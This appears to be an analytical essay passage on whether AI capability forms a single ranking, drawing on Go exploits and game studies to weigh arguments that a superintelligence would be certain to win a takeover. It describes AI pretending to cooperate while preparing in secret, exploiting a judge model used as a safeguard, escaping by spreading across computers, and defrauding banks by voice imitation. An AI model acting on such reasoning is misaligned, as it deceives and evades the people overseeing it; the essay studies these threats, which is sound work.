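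SocialGym avoids the problem because the rules decide who wins. It also used another language model to score every player from the transcripts. Among pairs of players in the same game, the one with the better result had the better score 92.5% of the time, counting ties as half. But the judge could see the outcome in the transcript, and the figure fell to 81% without its score for achieving goals. The judge scored players separately, so this test measured its accuracy and could not have revealed a cycle.

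### Objections to any single scale

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that no amount of data would justify a single scale. Like Legg and Hutter, they understand general intelligence as the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, but they think any way of sorting and weighting those goals and environments would be arbitrary. A system that scores 3.56 under one scheme will score very differently under another that is equally plausible. Weights based on what people find important only measure how closely a system resembles people, who can't sense electric fields or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads.

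They expect AI to be "strange", combining superhuman skill with errors that few humans would make, sometimes within one domain. KataGo's losses to ring attacks fit this description well. In their view, a surprising failure doesn't show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence. By the same reasoning, a system with outstanding general intelligence may still fail in ways that an opponent can cause on purpose.

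If one system is better than another at every task, every set of weights puts it first, so the choice of weights matters only when each system is better at some tasks. Comparisons between models several years apart come close to the first case, and the stable top four in Game Arena suggests that some comparisons between current models do too. But all seven ways of combining the results started from the same ten games, and anyone who cared mainly about Dots and Boxes would put Carbon last. The choice of weights matters most for systems of similar overall ability but different design, which are also the systems people most want to rank.

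*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more narrowly that although a higher score usually indicates a better model, nobody can measure how much better. Someone who gets six answers out of ten on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets four, but nobody would conclude that they are 50% better.

According to the essay, the spacing of models on the Epoch index depends on the assumed curve. Under that curve, rising from 27% to 50% or from 50% to 73% on a benchmark with a slope of 1 represents one unit of capability. Other curves can fit the scores about as well but would space the models differently. If each benchmark is allowed its own curve shape, the data determine only the order of the models. Epoch, by contrast, says that in theory a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on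 its scale.

A defender of the index can reply that the choice of curve rarely matters much in practice. According to the essay, index values correlate at about 0.97 with the models' rank order, so most reasonable curves would give a similar picture. The complaint does count against treating capability as additive, but it matters even less to whether strength forms a total order, because an order needs no units.

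The essay makes an exception for games, treating Elo as a sound measure because being good at a game is almost the same as winning it. But a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, is a bigger problem for a scale than the lack of a unit, because the strategies can't even be ranked.

### Models that nobody trained to exploit

Developers had trained all the models in both sets of games for general use, not to beat a particular rival, and the researchers then paired them off. This matters because cycles in AlphaStar's league were far more common when exploiters were involved.

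The closest thing to an exploiter in these studies was a page of strategy advice. He et al. had GPT-5-mini write it after playing ten games of Werewolves against itself and reading the transcripts. With this guide, the werewolves' win rate against GPT-5-mini without it rose from 37% to 67%. The same method made little difference in two other games, and three more rounds of play and revision did no better overall than the first guide. When the model wrote a guide from the rules alone, the werewolves won only 18% of games.

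A rival that could practise against one fixed model would find more to exploit, including habits that an overall rating doesn't show. In SocialGym's bargaining game, GPT-5-mini accepted 81% of offers that gave it less than half, while GPT-4o rejected 78% of such offers. An opponent that learned this could keep offering GPT-5-mini the smaller share and offer GPT-4o an even split. With thousands of practice games, it would probably find subtler habits too.

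## From more capable to certain to win: the argument about general dominance

Exploitable habits would matter little if a model were strong enough to win anyway. Many warnings about advanced AI assume general dominance, meaning that the system would win against all opponents in most contests that matter, not only on average or in one game. The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to Lawfare's review, the book leaves three questions unsettled, including whether a hostile AI would succeed against humanity.

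### The argument and its premises

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out an earlier version in *Superintelligence* (2014). He calls a winning lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough technology and other assets for complete world domination. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) opened an online discussion of this idea. *Superintelligence 8*, the next part of her reading guide, lists six abilities that could help an AI take control: improving its own intelligence, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. Bostrom calls one of these a superpower only if the system's ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. A system with one superpower could use it to gain others. It would then prepare in secret while pretending to cooperate, and act openly when it was ready.

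Yudkowsky and Soares use "superintelligence" for AI that "exceeds every human at almost every mental task", in a passage that *Book Review* quotes. Their chapter on the conflict is titled "We'd Lose".

Both books also argue that such a system would probably want control. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a premise-by-premise reconstruction, keeps that question separate. One premise is that a system of any intelligence could have almost any final goal. Another is that nearly every goal gives it a reason to acquire resources. A third is that it would have the means to bring everything on Earth, including people, under its control. Only the third is about winning, and it depends on several further claims:

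| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| The AI is far better than people at nearly all mental tasks | A large average advantage |
| Those abilities bring it money, weapons and infrastructure | A large average advantage and enough resources to start with |
| People have no strategy that usually beats it | No cycle in which a human strategy beats the AI |
| It can finish the contest before people recover | Speed, or several attempts |

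If all strategies formed a total order with the AI's at the top, the third claim would follow, because no lower-ranked opponent could be the favourite. A total order isn't necessary, though, because the AI could be favoured against every human strategy even if those strategies formed cycles among themselves. Even a total order wouldn't make the AI certain to win, because a favourite may have only a 51% chance, so the argument also requires a large gap in strength.

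### The chess-engine comparison

Yudkowsky and Soares explain their confidence by comparing AI to the chess program Stockfish. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the book's website, they point out that they couldn't predict Stockfish 17's moves, since that would take equal skill at chess, but they could easily predict that it would beat them. They say that, likewise, as an AI acting in the real world gets smarter, its actions become harder to predict but its success becomes easier to predict.

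This reasoning is sound for ordinary opponents, and it would have been sound for KataGo in early 2022. KataGo would have beaten a randomly chosen person, but it lost to Kellin Pelrine, who had learned the ring attack. A record of wins against people who play normally is weak evidence of how a system will do against an opponent who has prepared to exploit a particular flaw.

Stockfish has blind spots too. *Generalisation Isn't Actually That Important* describes a position in which the engine suggested a line as winning when it only led to a draw. Leela Chess Zero, which relies on a neural network, does no better on such positions. Stockfish still easily beats human players, and the essay concludes from this that an AI could take over the world without being better than people at every task.

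That is true, but some blind spots are much more dangerous than others. A mistake that appears only in composed puzzles won't lose an engine any games. Large rings are also rare in normal Go, but a person who knows the attack can steer the game towards one. How often a weakness shows up in ordinary play is therefore a poor guide to how much it would matter against an opponent who is looking for it.

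### Starting with less

In a normal chess game, Stockfish starts with as many pieces as its opponent. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues that an AI trying to conquer the world would start at a disadvantage. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, he imagines an AI a hundred times smarter than people at everything people do. A casual player could still beat it at chess if it had only a king and pawns. Hoel expects that great human players could consistently beat it at StarCraft if it had to start 30 seconds late. Taking over the world alone would be like starting a StarCraft game with one worker when the opponent's bases already cover the map.

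Extra pieces or time make one side stronger against every opponent, so Hoel's examples involve no cycles and are consistent with a single scale. They challenge the second claim in the table, that greater ability would bring enough power. Hoel doesn't test the StarCraft figure, but the general point is hard to dispute, since no chess player can win every position.

Its force depends on what the AI starts with. One reader of Hoel's essay replied that people may hand control to AI by letting it make more and more decisions until they can't manage without it. People would then be the ones who started with one worker.

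*Superintelligence 8* quotes a review by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts that more intelligence would bring a matching increase in power. Bostrom argues that a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans enormous power over other animals. Davis replies that a much larger increase came before humans appeared and had no such effect.

In the discussion under *Superintelligence 7*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano roughly estimated that if a team with a billion-dollar budget became a thousand times more productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. At ten thousand times, it would have only a modest share of world output. He thought a decisive lead would probably require a fast and unexpected jump in ability.

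Another participant cited the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru, in which a few hundred men defeated empires of millions, as evidence that a small group with better technology can win. Others replied that disease and many local allies had helped the Spanish. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that an AI could recruit human allies as well. I think this answers the point about allies well, but the examples were chosen because the invaders won. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men inland from the Florida coast in 1528, and only four survived.

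People might also have help from weaker AI systems. According to a comment in the same discussion, the grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky, assisted by an older chess program rated about 3,050, lost a match to Stockfish, then rated 3,290, by 3.5 to 0.5. Based on the ratings, the older program alone would lose by about 3.2 to 0.8 on average. Four games are very few, but they give no sign that adding a grandmaster helped.

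### Whether intelligence is one variable

Some critics reject the idea of ranking minds. The technology writer Kevin Kelly, in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, compares the scale of intelligence to the old ladder of evolution, with humans on the top rung. Kelly says no such ladder exists, because every living species has an equally long line of successful ancestors. A squirrel can remember where it put thousands of acorns, which no person could do. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, and that a mind built to do everything will lose to specialised ones because engineers must always make trade-offs.

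Hoel makes a similar case in a 2017 essay, since republished on The Intrinsic Perspective, and supports it with the "no free lunch" theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready. These show that any algorithm's advantage on one class of problems is offset by worse performance on another. For example, any rule that predicts the third digit of a three-digit binary sequence from the first two will be right for exactly four of the eight possible sequences.

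The theorem gives every possible problem equal weight, including sequences with no pattern. Real problems do have patterns, and a rule that fits them will do better. Hoel accepts this limit of the theorem and relies instead on a looser principle, that getting better at one thing tends to make a mind worse at another. One reader objected that people are still better than lizards at a huge variety of things. There may be a point beyond which a mind can't improve at one thing without getting worse at another, but nothing shows that people are near it. Hoel later added that single systems had become good at many tasks, and now expects human-level AI within a lifetime, but not the kind of superintelligence Bostrom describes.

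Yudkowsky and Soares accept that intelligence consists of many skills. In *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, they write that if one sibling is better at composing music and the other at writing novels, there may be no way to say who is smarter. But if one is better at a single thing and the other at two thousand, it is silly to call them equals. Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* uses the example of baseball, where a centre fielder must run, throw and hit. Every major-league centre fielder is far better than the essay's author at all three, so the number of skills doesn't prevent a clear comparison.

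Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to remain better than AI at some things for as long as the two have different architectures. The dominance argument can allow for that, because it requires AI to have a large lead only in the skills that decide conflicts. Being better at remembering where acorns are buried would not help people much. Kelly and Hoel therefore weaken the first two claims less than they suppose.

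The baseball example, however, doesn't establish the third claim. People know which skills a centre fielder needs, but one reader of the Princeton essay asked whether we understand intelligence that well. Before 2022, KataGo was better than any person at every part of Go that an expert would have thought to list, but nobody would have listed recognising when a large ring of stones was in danger. Hoel's remark that specialists beat generalists is more relevant here than the theorem, because an exploiter is such a specialist.

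### A counter that nobody knows about yet

If cycles can include very strong players, people might be able to beat an AI that is better than they are at almost everything. KataGo lost to a novice-level program, and repairs did not stop new attacks. Go has fixed rules and no hidden information, so it should be one of the easiest places for a strong program to be safe. The real world contains many more unfamiliar situations in which an AI could make a serious mistake. The AI might also fail to detect the weakness, as KataGo did.

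In *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, written for the research organisation FAR.AI, members of the team that attacked KataGo conclude that a capable system isn't necessarily robust, and that worst-case performance is lagging behind typical performance (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023). They expect that powerful future systems may also fail in surprising ways, however capable they seem.

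They don't present this as good news for people. Many proposals for controlling AI use a second AI to judge the first and reward it for behaving well. If the judge has a weakness, the first AI can earn high marks by exploiting it instead of doing its task. The more dangerous system is then exploiting a fixed safeguard that people rely on, so cycles can help the AI as well as people.

Humans might also counter an AI with something much cruder than a trick of play. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that states could sabotage a rival's AI project to stop that rival from dominating the world, using cyberattacks to spoil a training run or missiles to destroy a data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this relatively easy and believe the threat already restrains the leading powers. An attacker would need to be better than the AI only at damaging buildings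 or computers.

But this counter may work only for a limited time. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that if only one country had superintelligence, it might overwhelm others as the conquistadors did the Aztecs. Sabotage works best while a project still depends on buildings whose locations are known. If the AI had already spread to computers around the world, or had persuaded a government to protect it, the same attack would probably achieve much less.

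### Who gets to practise

The most serious reply is that the Go attack needed a target that didn't change and a great deal of practice, and a real opponent might have neither. An army, for example, can't lose a war millions of times to learn how to win it. The adversary needed 200 million training steps to win consistently against KataGo without search, and about 300 million more to beat a strongly superhuman version.

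However, people could do most of this practice in advance. A company that releases a model keeps a copy, and can train an exploiter against that frozen copy for as long as it can pay for the computing, even if the deployed version later changes. Gleave and colleagues call adversarial testing essential for any high-stakes use.

Such testing has limits. Go can be simulated exactly, but nobody has an accurate simulation of a struggle over an economy or an electricity network. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, which KataGo could not do. If the model keeps learning or trains a successor, a weakness found in the old copy may be gone by the time anyone needs it. Developers will usually want to repair the flaws they find, and if they kept one secret as a last defence, a criminal who discovered it could use it too.

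A related reply is that a real conflict may allow only one attempt. If people lose the first time, they can't train against the strategy that beat them. But the AI may have only one attempt too, because a failed takeover would give people a reason to shut it down. On this view, the AI should wait until it is sure of winning.

Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, explains that an AI might act before it is certain to win, either to gain independence or to avoid losing to a more powerful AI that would arrive later. Sotala therefore adds the idea of a major strategic advantage, which is enough to cause a global catastrophe but not necessarily to win. People could defeat such an AI and still suffer hundreds of millions of deaths.

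An AI might also accept poor odds. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's view that many of the things that stop people from using a decisive advantage wouldn't stop an artificial system. Most people would not bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, but an AI with different goals might. It could therefore be dangerous to people without being certain to win.

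### Institutions as fixed policies

The stronger side can also look for weaknesses. AI models have already helped researchers find flaws in the cryptography that protects the internet, and human organisations may be easier targets than KataGo. An institution behaves like a fixed policy when its written rules determine its response. Courts, banks and armies often publish those rules and keep them for years. Suppose a bank confirms large payments by phoning the customer. An AI that could imitate the customer's voice could practise with small payments, where failure has minor consequences, and then use the same method at every bank with the same rule.

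Institutions can change, but slowly enough that an opponent that learns in a week can effectively treat a law that takes two years to amend as fixed. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that rapid AI progress would force decisions much faster than human institutions are designed to make them, with no time for slow trial and error.

People can also abandon the rules, which KataGo could not do. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 8*, one reader worried that a trading AI might gather trillions of dollars and use the money to gain power. Another replied that governments would close the stock markets first, or make buyers come in person and sign on paper. This answer seems right for an attack everybody can see, but it works less well if the AI hides its gains, or if closing the market would hurt people more than letting the trading continue. Differences between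 countries' legal systems also offer some protection, because a trick that works on one may fail on another.

An AI that is good at finding other players' weaknesses won't necessarily find its own. Self-play never exposed how vulnerable KataGo's circular groups of stones were to capture. A more advanced system, or its developers, could deliberately train opponents to exploit its weaknesses. This would probably remove many flaws, but in Go and StarCraft such training protected mainly against attacks like those already found.

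The last reply is that an AI with many ways to reach its goal needs only one of them to work. Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* describes several ways an AI could become dangerously capable or escape control, any one of which might lead to disaster. Some of the dangerous abilities could appear well before full superintelligence. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that AI systems with roughly human abilities could win through numbers if they worked together, so the danger may not depend on a huge lead in intelligence.

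Having many routes helps most when people would need a different defence against each. If several routes depend on the same data centres, one well-timed attack could block them all. A million copies of one model have a similar weakness. They share the same blind spots, so a method that defeats one copy may defeat the rest until somebody changes them.

### How much a possible counter matters

A simple model shows how these points fit together. Suppose an AI wins 95% of ordinary encounters with people. With probability q, people have a counter, which they always use and which works 90% of the time. The AI then wins only 10% of encounters. Its overall chance in a single encounter is

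0.95(1 − q) + 0.10q = 0.95 − 0.85q

If q is 10%, the AI wins 86.5% of the time. It remains the favourite until q reaches about 53%, so the possibility of a counter isn't enough to make people the likely winners. But even a fairly small q rules out near-certainty, since the AI's chance of winning is above 90% only if q is below 6%. Nobody knows the value of q for a future system, and the other numbers are illustrative.

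The number of attempts can matter even more. If the AI has n attempts and needs only one success, its chance is

(1 − q)(1 − 0.05ⁿ) + q(1 − 0.9ⁿ)

If one defeat would finish it, for example because people would then switch it off, it has to win all n encounters. Its chance is then

(1 − q)0.95ⁿ + q(0.1ⁿ)

These formulas assume that people either have the counter throughout or never have it, and that each attempt otherwise succeeds or fails independently. The table shows the AI's chance of success:

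| Probability of a counter (q) | One encounter | Needs one win in ten | Must win all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | over 99% | 60% |
| 10% | 87% | 97% | 54% |
| 25% | 74% | 91% | 45% |
| 50% | 53% | 83% | 30% |
| 100% | 10% | 65% | under 1% |

Even if people have no counter, an AI that must win every time has a 40% chance of losing at least once in ten encounters. An AI that can keep trying, however, will probably succeed eventually even if people certainly have a counter. At q = 25%, the difference between needing one win and needing ten is 46 percentage points, far more than the effect of the counter in either column.

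The second column applies only if each attempt gives the AI an independent chance of success. Suppose instead that the counter has a 90% chance of blocking every route and otherwise blocks none. With ten attempts and q = 50%, the AI's overall chance falls from 83% to 55%, because a counter that blocks one attempt blocks them all.

Practice raises q. If each trial against a copy had an independent 1% chance of finding a counter, 75 trials would raise q to 53% and make a single encounter about even. If the chance were one in a million, people would need roughly 750,000 trials to reach the same q. That is impossible in a war but may be feasible in a simulation, if anyone can build a good enough one. Real exploiters learn from their failures, so they could need fewer trials. The AI's own testing lowers q. If the AI finds and blocks four out of five counters first, a q of 50% falls to 10%, and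 the AI's chance of winning one encounter rises from 53% to 87%.

Learning during the conflict matters only if the AI survives its first defeat. With q = 25%, an AI that never adapts wins 74% of 20 encounters on average. If it can repair the weakness as soon as the counter works once, its average rises to 94%. But if the first defeat ends the conflict, the AI must win all 20 encounters, which it has a 27% chance of doing.
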